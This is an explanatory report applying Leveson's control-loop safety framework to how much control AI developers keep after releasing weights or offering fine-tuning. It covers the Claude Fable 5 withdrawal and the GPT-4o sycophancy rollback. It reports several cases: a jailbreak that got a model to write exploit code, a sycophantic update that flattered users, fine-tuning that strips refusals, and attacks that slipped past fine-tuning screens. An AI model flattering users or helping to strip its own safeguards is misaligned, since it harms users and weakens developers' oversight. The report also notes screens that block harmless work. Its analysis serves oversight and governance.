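# Where developer control ends after frontier model weights or fine-tuning access are released

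## Control loops and the routes by which a model leaves its developer

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training a leading one costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Many developers (the organisations that trained the original models) keep their models on machines they run or rent and sell access over the internet. This lets them monitor how people use a model, correct it, refuse customers or take it offline. A developer can also allow customers to retrain the model, let a cloud company run it, install it inside a customer's own network, or publish it for anyone to download. Each of these choices transfers some of the developer's powers to others and leaves some that nobody holds any longer.

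Engineers who work on aircraft, chemical plants and spacecraft have terms for describing who can keep a system safe and how, and these terms fit AI models fairly well.

### Safety as a control problem

In *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist at MIT, describes safety as a control problem, in which an accident happens when nothing keeps the system inside the limits that safety requires. Older safety engineering mostly looked for the part that broke, but in Leveson's account an accident can happen while every part is working. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the Mars Polar Lander as an example. Its landing legs produced false signals as they unfolded. Engineers could have expected this, but the software requirements left it out. The software registered a touchdown and shut off the descent engines about 40 metres above the surface.

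The basic unit of the theory is a control loop. A developer might run a model as a paid service and employ a team to deal with abuse. Customers send requests to the developer's machines, which log them. The logs are feedback, meaning information about a process that reaches whoever has to control it. The team uses the logs to form a picture of each account, for example that one belongs to a small security firm testing its own products. Leveson calls such a picture a process model (not an AI model), and it may be wrong or out of date. If that account then starts producing tools for breaking into other people's systems, the team suspends it. The team is the controller, the suspension is a control action, and the account's use of the AI model is the controlled process. The team can see from new logs whether the requests have stopped.

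A controller can be an organisation or a program, and software may do much of an abuse team's work. The loop can fail at any point. A 2026 essay that borrows Leveson's title, *Engineering a Safer World*, applies her approach to AI and points out that a company running an AI agent uses logs to see what the agent does. The company would not see what the agent did if the logs were falsified, or what a copy of the agent did somewhere the logs do not cover.

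Leveson takes four conditions from control theory: a controller needs a goal, a way to affect the process, a model of the process, and a way to observe its state. The goal and the model of the process are inside the controller, so a company keeps them when it releases weights. Acting and observing depend on channels between the controller and the process, which a release can cut. If the company loses feedback, its model of the process also gradually becomes less accurate because nothing corrects it.

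Control loops can also sit above one another. Managers set the abuse team's rules and read its incident reports, and regulators, courts and insurers put pressure on the managers. Leveson draws this hierarchy as a safety control structure, in which each level constrains the one below and receives information back from it. A line on such a diagram means only that somebody can send a command, which the recipient may not obey. Pilots, for example, sometimes disregard air traffic control, occasionally for good reason.

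Leveson draws two hierarchies side by side, one for developing a system and one for operating it, and this is the most useful part of the picture for released models. An aircraft manufacturer may directly control only development, because airlines fly the planes. Safety then depends on the manufacturer telling the airlines which operating conditions its safety analysis assumed, and on the airlines reporting how the aircraft performs over its life. It is therefore neither strange nor necessarily dangerous for a developer to give up the operating loop, but problems arise if nobody else takes it over or if the two sides have no way to communicate.

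### Unsafe control actions and STPA

Leveson and Thomas define an unsafe control action as one that, in a particular context and under worst-case conditions, leads to a hazard. A hazard is a state of the system from which a loss will follow if the surroundings are bad enough. There are four kinds, and for the suspension of an account they might look like this:

- The controller does not act when it should. The team leaves open an account that is producing break-in tools.
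- The controller acts where acting does harm. The team suspends a hospital whose staff are relying on the model at that moment.
- The timing or the order is wrong. The team suspends the account a week after the customer saved the finished tools.
- The action stops too soon or goes on too long. The suspension lapses overnight, before anybody has reviewed the case.

The last kind applies only to actions that have a duration. Leveson and Thomas call the list provably complete, though it has sub-types in which an action is too weak, too strong or in the wrong direction.

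System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) applies this list. The analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. They then draw the control structure and ask how each control action could be unsafe in any of the four ways. They write each answer in a fixed form that names the controller, the kind of error, the action, the context and the hazard. For example, they might write "The abuse team does not suspend an account while that account is producing break-in tools" and then add the hazard this leads to. The context must be what is actually happening, not what the abuse team believes is happening.

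The analysts next ask why the unsafe action might happen. The controller may have a mistaken belief, perhaps because logs were missing, or its rule for suspending accounts may be bad. The analysts also look for cases in which the controller chooses the right action but nothing carries it out, such as when a developer announces the withdrawal of a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. They then turn these findings into design requirements.

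*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) tested whether STPA works for AI by applying it to a sepsis warning system for premature babies, an insulin-dosing algorithm and a set of image generators. STPA's main concepts carried over, with adjustments for how opaque some models are and how varied their outputs can be. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) applied STPA to institutions as much as to software. Eight participants from a Dutch municipality, civil society groups and ombudsman offices took part in mapping a tool that helps caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. The exercise found hazards that the city's public register of algorithms would not have revealed by itself, including that people might be unable to contest a wrong decision.

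These studies show that people can carry out the analysis and that it finds things. They are much weaker evidence that the analysis makes AI systems safer, and *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) still lists as an open question whether the usefulness of Leveson's accident model carries over to AI. The first conclusion is probably enough for working out who can still do what to a released model.

### Weights, inference, fine-tuning and derivatives

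A trained model is stored as a long list of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, has about a trillion weights. At one byte per weight, the file is roughly a terabyte and fits on an ordinary disk.

Inference is the use of a model's weights to turn a request into an answer. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can do it without the developer's help or knowledge, but the computing power is an obstacle for a model of this size. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) separates release from access because a developer can make weights available to everybody while only a few have the machines and skill to use them. Much of the use of a large published model may therefore run through inference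 hosts, companies that run the model on their own machines and sell access to it.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on selected data, which changes the model's weights and behaviour. It can add skills. Mistral trained Large 4 for three more weeks before publishing it, and the model's coding and cyber-defence scores went up. Fine-tuning can also remove restraints. Developers train their models to refuse some requests, and that training stays in the weights after release. This makes it somewhat like what Leveson calls a passive control, such as a shield or a fence, which protects without anyone watching it. Refusal training protects less reliably, though, because people who hold the weights can fine-tune the refusals away. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes safeguards on downloadable models as much easier to remove than those on closed ones.

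A derivative is a model made by altering another model, and a modifier is anyone other than the developer who makes one. Other people can then modify the derivative, so a model in use may be several steps removed from anything the developer tested.

### The routes out

Researchers usually sort releases by how much access outsiders get. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises the best-known scale, Irene Solaiman's gradient, which runs from fully closed models through staged release, hosted access and cloud or API access (an API lets other programs send requests to the model) to downloadable weights and full openness. This section instead orders releases by how much control the developer keeps, and includes a step that Solaiman's gradient lacks, for closed models installed on a customer's own machines.

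1. The developer's own service. The weights stay on machines that the developer runs or rents, and customers only send requests. Toby Shevlane's term for this kind of arrangement is structured access: the developer can enforce its policies, monitor use and revoke access.
2. Managed fine-tuning. The customer supplies data and gets a derivative to use, but the service does the training and the customer never receives the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives OpenAI's GPT-5 as an example. The developer still has its logs and its off switch, but a customer now has a hand in how the model behaves.
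3. A cloud partner. Another company runs the model in its data centres and sells access to its own customers. The public still cannot get the weights. Who reads the logs and who can close an account depends on how the two companies have divided the work.
4. An isolated customer network. The developer or a partner installs a closed model on machines with no connection to the outside, for a defence ministry, say. Nothing comes back unless somebody at the customer sends it.
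5. Gated download. People can have the weights once they have identified themselves or accepted terms. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, this often means no more than agreeing to share a username and email address, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), though some developers ask for more.
6. Public download. Anybody can take the weights, and the developer need not know who did. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, calls this open weights and keeps "open source" for models that come with their training data and code as well. The extra material helps people who want to study or rebuild a model. It makes little difference to whether the developer can get the model back.

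Developer control drops most sharply between the isolated network and the gated download. The customer on an isolated network is known to the developer and bound by a contract. A downloader can pass the file to people whose names the developer never collected, so the developer gets feedback from the gate only once, at the moment of download. Hugging Face can take a model down, which deters many casual users, but no one can recall the copies already made.

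Developers' loss of control over downloaded models matters more now that those models are no longer only old or weak. On 3 December 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the proprietary frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. In February, the International AI Safety Report had estimated a lag of just under a year for the best open models. The two estimates use different measures, so they do not show a trend, but both put open models within a year of the best closed ones.

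### Control, contractual right and responsibility

A party controls a deployed model only if it can both act on the model and learn what the model is doing. This test is based on Leveson's pair of channels. Leveson and Thomas note that drawing a control structure can by itself reveal controllers that lack the feedback to choose a safe action, and parties that receive feedback they can't act on. For example, a developer that installs a model in an isolated network with a licence key that expires every year can shut the model down by withholding the next key, but has no way of knowing whether it should. A researcher who finds a dangerous derivative on a public site knows what is wrong but can't shut the model down.

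This test defines control more narrowly than Leveson does. She counts law, insurance and workplace culture as controls, and in her sense a licence that forbids weapons work is one too. But a licence acts on a person, who may or may not then act on the model. A contractual right therefore belongs one level up in the hierarchy, where it constrains whoever runs the model, and its effect depends on how likely the developer is to notice a breach and act on it. Conversely, a company that hosts a published model has control even without a contract with the developer, because it can cut off an abusive customer within minutes.

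Legal responsibility is separate from control. Leveson writes that blame "is not an engineering concept; it is a legal or moral one." Dries Buytaert, the founder of the open-source project Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control* (2026) that developers should answer for testing and release, distributors for the origin and integrity of files, product builders for the permissions they give a model, and users for deliberate misuse. The rule is attractive, but it is a proposal about what the law should do, and a legislature can impose a duty on someone who has no means of carrying it out. Responsibility can outlast control even under Buytaert's rule. The developer controlled the decision to publish, so it may have to answer for that decision years later, when it can neither see nor stop the model.

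## Which control actions each form of release removes

According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the developer of a closed model can update safety filters, revoke access, monitor usage patterns and shut the system down. A slightly finer list makes the release routes easier to compare.

- Admit or refuse users. The developer decides who gets an account and can check identities first.
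- Filter inputs and outputs. Separate programs, often smaller AI models called classifiers, check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous.
- Log use. The developer stores requests and answers for long enough to search them for abuse.
- Suspend accounts. One customer loses access and everyone else carries on.
- Patch. The developer corrects the model or the safeguards around it, and users get the correction without doing anything.
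- Roll back. The developer puts an earlier version of the model in place of the current one.
- Withdraw. The developer stops serving the model to anyone.

Logging is really feedback, but it belongs here because a developer that can't log has little basis for choosing among the other six.

### The actions by route

In the table below, "kept" means the developer can take the action alone. "Shared" means the action depends partly on another party. "Lost" means the developer cannot take the action, though somebody else may be able to. The entries describe the usual case, and a contract can change some of them.

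| Action | Own service | Managed fine-tuning | Cloud partner | Isolated network | Gated download | Public download |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit or refuse users | Kept | Kept | Shared | Shared | Shared | Lost |
| Filter inputs and outputs | Kept | Kept | Shared | Shared | Lost | Lost |
| Log use | Kept | Kept | Shared | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Suspend accounts | Kept | Kept | Shared | Lost | Lost | Lost |
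| Patch | Kept | Shared | Shared | Shared | Lost | Lost |
| Roll back | Kept | Kept | Shared | Shared | Lost | Lost |
| Withdraw | Kept | Kept | Shared | Shared | Lost | Lost |

Managed fine-tuning leaves the developer nearly all its control, including a chance to check the customer's training data, but it makes faults harder to patch. If the developer retrains the original model to remove a fault, the customer's derivative keeps the fault until somebody repeats the fine-tuning on the corrected model, and only the customer can fully judge whether the result still does its job. The developer can add a filter in the meantime.

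A developer that offers a model through a cloud partner may have the power to log users' exchanges but agree not to use it. GitHub (2026), the software platform owned by Microsoft, warned users of its Copilot coding assistant that the AI company Anthropic would keep their exchanges with one new model, Claude Fable 5, for up to 30 days to run its safety classifiers. Anthropic's other models in Copilot stayed under a zero-retention rule. When GitHub (2026) announced the next version in September, it offered approved enterprises zero retention for Fable 5 as well.

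On an isolated network, the developer chooses the customer, who then decides who can use the model. The developer's filters keep working if the customer leaves them on. Someone must physically bring in any patch or older version. For a gated download, "shared" applies only to the first person who downloads the file.

Some of the entries for downloads may look harsh because developers can't enforce the safeguards and fixes they publish. A developer can release filters along with the weights, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) says these can be very valuable, but that anyone who has the model can trivially disable them. A developer can also publish a corrected version, but *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) points out that nobody can force users of an open model to update, so the fault remains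 in any old copies people keep.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5 as the version for general use, with strong safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5 as a version with fewer safeguards for a few trusted partners working on cyber-defence. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets round a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

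Amazon took its report to the US government on the evening of Thursday 11 June. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the company was given 90 minutes to take both models down during a call at 1 p.m. Eastern time, and Fortune (2026) reports the same deadline. Anthropic did not meet it. At 5:21 p.m. the company received a Commerce Department letter barring foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic took about four and a half hours to comply, ending public access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

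The letter told Anthropic to cut off only foreigners, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic withdrew access for everyone worldwide because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, remarks in passing that a total shutdown may also have served a political purpose. That is possible, but the technical explanation seems sufficient. A service with hundreds of millions of users can't sort them by nationality in one evening unless it has already been collecting that information. Anthropic could refuse users but lacked the feedback to refuse only those the letter covered.

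Cloud partners also stopped serving the models. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, sells Claude models through Bedrock, which keeps customers' data inside Amazon's infrastructure. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) preserves the status notice AWS posted at 9:26 p.m. Eastern time, in which AWS explained that Anthropic had asked it to revoke both models for all users in all regions. Reuters' *Brief* reported the same. GitHub suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot that day. Anthropic later promised to re-enable the model on Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry too, so customers there had evidently lost it. Anthropic could not revoke access on Bedrock itself and had to ask AWS, which acted promptly. The table therefore lists withdrawal through a cloud partner as "shared".

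Access came back in stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of organisations. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) puts the list at over 100 US companies and federal agencies. In a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The department lifted the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) found it working on Bedrock the same day.

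In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and sends blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The new classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than the old one. Anthropic could make this correction for every user at once, which a developer cannot do after publishing a model's weights.

The legal basis for the order was shaky. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department used an "is informed" letter, which lets it tell a single company in confidence that it now needs a licence to export something. The essay casts doubt on whether answering a foreign user's question is an export, since the weights never move. The order still worked. Anthropic had refused a telephone request, but it obeyed the letter, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports was backed by financial and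 civil penalties. In one evening, the command passed from the department to Anthropic, then to AWS, and then to AWS customers' accounts. Each organisation in that sequence was known and could act on the one below it.

### A rollback, and two models that nobody can recall

OpenAI used the same sort of power on a smaller scale in April 2025. On Friday the 25th, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that turned out to be sycophantic. The model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) attributes this partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The update had done well in formal tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy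 and launched the update anyway.

By Sunday it was clear from early use that something was wrong. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before a conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid introducing new faults. OpenAI learned of the fault by watching people use the model, and could correct it because the company still ran the model.

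In August of that year OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, giving up these remedies for that model. Casper and colleagues report that it is downloaded over 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, and conclude that OpenAI could not have reversed the release as it reversed the GPT-4o update. In the model card, the document that accompanies the weights, OpenAI warns that if attackers fine-tune away the refusals, it will be unable to add safeguards or revoke access. Companies that want the protections of OpenAI's own service may have to build them themselves.

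OpenAI's decision to publish gpt-oss-120b was hard to get right in advance. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* reports that the model came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical know-how relevant to biological weapons. Other leading open models did about as well, which made the release look less consequential, but OpenAI still concluded that the release could add new capabilities in this area. If the company underestimated the danger, it can publish a warning or a safer version, but people who want the original will keep it.

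Microsoft tried to withdraw a published model in April 2024. A team at Microsoft Research Asia released WizardLM-2, a family of language models, and deleted it from GitHub and Hugging Face within hours because the team had skipped a required test for toxic output. OctoAI, a company that was hosting the model, dates the announcement to Monday, 15 April, while a news report quoted on Slashdot dates the release to Tuesday, 16 April. The team's apology, which Android Authority reproduces, is also dated 16 April. The researchers were in China, so time zones may explain the difference.

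According to an employee cited in the report on Slashdot, Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board must approve every model before publication. The rule was suitable, but the team published the model before getting approval. Deleting the model was a sensible response, but it failed because Microsoft could not remove other people's copies. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* found that several people had already downloaded the model and uploaded it again to both sites. OctoAI was still inviting visitors to try it after the withdrawal. DeepInfra's *WizardLM-2-7B* (2024) offers the smaller version, with a file date of 16 April 2024, on a page that also advertises Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a much later model.

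The stakes were probably low, because the largest WizardLM-2 was a fine-tuned version of Mixtral-8x22B, which people could already download. But after the model had been online for a few hours, its developer could no longer recall it, and a more dangerous model would have spread in the same way.

### Why a closed model can open and an open one cannot close

A developer can open a closed model at any time. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, a language model that it began releasing in stages in February 2019, and published the full version, with about 1.5 billion weights, later that year. By then, according to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), testing had exposed some, but by no means all, of the model's capabilities and limitations.

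*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) calls the open release of weights irreversible. This is because people can copy them so easily. A developer can withdraw a hosted model by stopping the machines that it or its partners run, but to withdraw a published model, it would have to find every copy, including those on offline disks, and get each owner to delete theirs. Copies are exact, so a single surviving one is enough for the model to spread again.

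This gives a developer that is unsure about a model a reason to wait, even if it thinks the model is probably safe. Waiting to publish a model that proves harmless deprives the public of some months of open access, but publishing one that proves dangerous can't be undone. How much weight this deserves depends on what the developer would learn by waiting. Casper and colleagues favour staged deployment because a period of partial access lets a developer watch for unexpected uses and change its safeguards or plans before releasing the weights. Waiting can also delay independent safety research. The same paper credits the publication of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 with making such research possible on a model near the frontier.

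Withdrawing a hosted model doesn't undo everything either. Customers keep the answers they have already received and can use them for distillation, which the Harvard Law Review essay describes as sending a model a massive number of questions and training another model on the replies. A competitor that has done this keeps some of the withdrawn model's abilities.

*Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* argues that progress, especially in closed models, makes older and more vulnerable open models less attractive for malicious use. This offers limited reassurance, because someone who wants a model without safeguards will replace an old one only with a better one that they can also use without safeguards, which rules out a well-guarded closed model.

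### When withdrawal does harm

People who depend on a hosted model can suddenly lose it through no fault of their own. Legion, a US company that makes software for litigators and employs developers in Canada, sued the US government on 23 June over the loss of Fable 5. Bloomberg's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) quotes Legion as calling the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential". As the plaintiff, Legion had good reason to describe the harm strongly, and Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available. The complaint would have been much harder to dismiss if Legion had had no older model to use. OpenAI's users, by contrast, went straight from the sycophantic GPT-4o to its predecessor.

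CEPA, a think tank, argues that the shutdown order, though meant to prevent cyberattacks, also hurt cyber-defenders, who got no warning or transition period. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her, and told Axios that the researchers had asked the model only what ordinary defenders would ask. The government saw it very differently. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays the account of David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, who said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and accused Anthropic of putting its product ahead of safety.

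Whoever can order a withdrawal can also do so for bad reasons. Earlier in 2026, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Outsiders had no good way to tell whether the order was a punishment, because the government acted by confidential letter and had published no standard for when it would act. Rozenshtein thinks Congress should set such standards and a defined process. Anthropic took a similar position in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), accepting that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments but objecting to how the US government acted in this case.

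A standard would have to set how much proof to require before a withdrawal. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes a test based on whether a model adds to what adversaries can already do from one based only on whether it has a sensitive capability. The first test keeps restrictions rare. The argument for the second is that a government can't take a capability back once it has spread, so waiting for proof may mean acting too late.

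In Anthropic's own testing, every other model it tried could reproduce the exploit from the Amazon report, including Kimi K2.7, a later version of the open-weight Kimi K2 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic was not a neutral tester, but if the result is right, the order denied attackers very little. The argument for acting early is much stronger for a capability that no downloadable model has yet.

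A company in Legion's position could protect itself by running an open-weight model, probably a somewhat weaker one, on its own machines. No developer could then switch the model off, and a government would have to act against the company to stop its use. Reddie notes that open-weight models have so far not been subject to export restrictions, because nobody can contain their distribution once they are public.

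## Control actions kept in managed fine-tuning services

In managed fine-tuning, the provider, which may be the developer or a cloud company, keeps the weights and the powers that come with hosting the model. It can also inspect the customer's training data and test the fine-tuned model before anyone uses it.

Suppose an insurer wants a model that sorts claims letters the way its own staff do.

### Admission, choice of model and the training file

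The insurer first needs permission to fine-tune. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages and now permits only organisations that already use a fine-tuned model. At this step, a provider can see the account's history and refuse the customer.

The provider also decides which models customers can fine-tune. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists three models for the default method, in which the customer supplies sample requests with good answers. All three are from the GPT-4.1 family, released in April 2025. GPT-5 is not listed, although the International AI Safety Report gives it as an example of a model open to fine-tuning. Google's *Fine-tune Gemini on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* uses Gemini 3.5 Flash, which Google describes as lightweight. The only Claude model in AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* is Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024. None of these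 is its developer's strongest model. Cost may fully explain these choices, but they also limit the damage if a customer removes the safeguards, because the resulting model is fairly weak.

Next, the insurer uploads its training file. OpenAI requires at least ten examples and reports improvements with 50 to 100. The provider can learn a good deal about the customer's purpose from this file and stop the job before training starts.

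Microsoft sells fine-tuning of OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud and automatically screens the training files. The 2025 version of Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* lists the screened categories as violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If the screen finds any of these above a set severity, the job fails. Microsoft then tells the customer which categories caused the failure and doesn't charge for the job. OpenAI blocks files with too many examples that break its usage policies, according to an error message that a customer quotes in *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum.

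### Testing and permission to deploy

Nobody can be sure from the file alone how the insurer's model will behave, so both companies test it after training. OpenAI assesses it in 13 categories, including hate, harassment, violence, sexual content involving minors, instructions for self-harm, propaganda and advice on illicit acts. Each category has its own pass threshold. If too many examples in a category fail, OpenAI blocks deployment and tells the customer which one. The customer can change the data and try again.

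Microsoft simulates conversations with the model, as it does when testing the original models, and checks for the same four kinds of harm it looks for in the file. If harmful answers come up more often than Microsoft's thresholds allow, the customer can't deploy the model. Customers can't loosen these thresholds, even if they have their own content filter settings elsewhere on Azure. When a customer pauses a job, Microsoft also runs a safety evaluation on the resulting checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training, before allowing its use.

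Neither company has a separate category for biological weapons or for cyberattacks, the danger that led to the shutdown of Claude Fable 5. OpenAI's category for illicit advice presumably covers some of this. Otherwise, the tests mostly cover offensive or openly harmful text, and a fine-tuned model could pass them while being more helpful to a skilled attacker than the original model.

Microsoft evaluates a fine-tuned model in a private workspace in the customer's own region and stores only whether the model is deployable. It does not keep the training data for the evaluation. An insurer whose training data includes confidential letters has good reason to want this, but it leaves Microsoft with less feedback. If the model later does harm, Microsoft will have a record that it passed, but not of its test answers or how close it came to failing. Microsoft could test the model again only if it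 still had a copy.

### Monitoring in use

The insurer's requests still go to the provider's machines, so the provider can monitor them. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes how the company sorts requests by risk. An organisation that repeatedly reaches a high level gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, the organisation loses access to the model. Customers can also attach a code to each of their users, so if one of the insurer's employees misused the model, OpenAI could block that person without affecting anyone else's access.

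But OpenAI describes these classifiers as covering GPT-5 and later models, and the models on its fine-tuning list are older. OpenAI runs safety checks on all fine-tuned models and reserves the right to block accounts, but its documented system of warnings and cut-offs does not clearly extend to a fine-tuned GPT-4.1. Control over such a model therefore depends more on the test before deployment.

### What the checks miss

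In 2023, researchers from Stanford, Princeton, Virginia Tech and IBM fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's public service for less than $0.20. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) reports that the model then complied with most harmful requests, including requests for things the examples had not covered. The researchers inferred that the training had removed a general restraint rather than taught the model anything new. They also found that fine-tuning models on popular, harmless datasets weakened the safeguards, though by less. A customer like the insurer could therefore make its model less safe without meaning to.

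OpenAI scheduled the fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model used in that experiment, for removal in October 2026. Stanford HAI concluded at the time of the experiment that closed models with a fine-tuning service are much closer to open models in risk. That conclusion is fair about what a fine-tuned model might output but less fair about control, because the provider can still refuse to deploy the model or shut it down later.

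A provider can refuse a harmful derivative only if it recognises it as harmful. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) used attacks published by other researchers to make eight harmful models with OpenAI's service. All eight got past the existing defences because those defences have two general weaknesses. A filter that reads training examples one at a time can miss an attack in which each example looks harmless by itself. Standard test questions can also miss a model that behaves badly only in conditions the test does not reproduce.

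Egler and colleagues then built an auditor, an AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4, to examine fine-tuning jobs as a suspicious human might. It could read the training file, question the original and fine-tuned models, compare their answers, and design further tests based on what it found in the file. It then gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10. The researchers ran it 20 times on each of eight harmful and five harmless models, and repeated this with different sets of tools, for more than 1,400 audits in total.

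With every tool available, the auditor caught 56.2% of the harmful cases (about 90 of 160 audits) at a false alarm rate of 1%. Asking the model a standard set of harmful questions, without looking at the training file, caught 19.4% at the same false alarm rate. Reading the file alone caught 23.1%. Most of the gain came from combining the two, since the auditor could use the file to work out what to ask the model.

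These numbers are uncertain because they rest on only five harmless models and shift a good deal with small changes in the rules. When the researchers allowed no false alarms, the auditor with every tool caught only 6.2%, while a version with fewer tools caught 45.3%. Having a second agent review ten separate audits may be more stable. When the agents had only the file and the two models, this approach caught 49.4% without a false alarm, compared with 5.6% for a single audit using the same tools. Claude Sonnet 4 is now an old model, and a stronger one would probably do better, although attackers have access to better models too.

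Even with a false alarm rate of 1%, most of the jobs the auditor flagged would probably be harmless, because nearly all customers of a fine-tuning service are presumably honest. If one job in a thousand were malicious, then in 100,000 jobs the auditor would catch about 56 of the 100 malicious ones and wrongly flag about 1,000 harmless ones, so roughly 19 in 20 flags would be false alarms. The real proportion might be lower, because the researchers chose some of their harmless models to be difficult. On these figures, a provider could reasonably use the auditor to decide which jobs a person should look at, but closing accounts based on its flags alone would be hard to justify.

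Some of the false alarms were partly justified. One model, trained on harmless text in Kashmiri, sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers were not very useful or coherent. The researchers found the same effect in 2023, and Egler and colleagues count it among the problems they have not solved. Such a model is hard to classify because the customer meant no harm but the model is less safe than the original. A provider that cares about how the model behaves should probably withhold it whatever the customer intended.

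### Clean data that fails the check

Strict checks also block legitimate work. OpenAI judged the training file of the customer in *Fine-tuning blocked* unsafe and would not allow it to be used to fine-tune any GPT-4.1 or GPT-4o model. The same file had worked on GPT-3.5, and OpenAI's public moderation model had flagged nothing in it, even at a very sensitive setting. A complaint in the same thread is about spending time and money on a dataset, only for OpenAI to block the same data a month later.

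Only the customers' side is public, and nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the data was as clean as the customers thought. The file may have resembled a known attack in a way the public moderation model does not check for. The complaint about missing explanations is easier to accept. A customer who doesn't know why a file failed cannot fix it, though a detailed explanation would be just as useful to an attacker. Naming the category of harm, as both companies do when a trained model fails, is a reasonable compromise, but it helps less when the customer believes nothing in the file belongs to any category.

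In Leveson and Thomas's terms, blocking a harmless job is a control action applied where it does harm. The harm is usually small, such as a delayed project or a wasted week. But customers whose harmless jobs are blocked often enough have a reason to fine-tune somewhere with no checks, and a provider has to consider that when it tightens its screening.

### Which services let the weights leave

Whether customers can take their derivative away depends mostly on whether the original model was public to begin with.

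Google hosts a fine-tuned Gemini on its own platform, where the customer sends requests to it. For open models, Google's sample code, in a copy hosted by Mintlify, instead writes the training results to a storage location that the customer specifies.

Amazon gives customers quite a lot of freedom with its Nova models but doesn't give them the weights. AWS's *Amazon Nova customization on SageMaker training jobs* says the trained checkpoint is kept in storage that the service manages. Customers can choose the type of machine their model runs on and how it scales with demand, according to AWS's *Announcing Amazon SageMaker Inference for custom Amazon Nova models*, but the machines are still Amazon's. A more expensive service, Nova Forge, lets customers add their own data at earlier stages of training. Info-Tech Research Group, an advisory firm, notes that Amazon's documentation describes no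 way to export those weights either.

Thinking Machines Lab, a US company, lets customers download the weights of models they train on Tinker, its fine-tuning service. Its *Manage Checkpoints* gives the download commands and points to instructions for publishing a model on Hugging Face. Its *Service Terms of Use* limits this to certain open models and the customer's modifications of them, and excludes the company's own models unless it agrees otherwise in writing. The company has since released its own open-weight model, Inkling. The software developer Simon Willison quotes the company's description of Inkling as a good base for customisation, though not the strongest model available.

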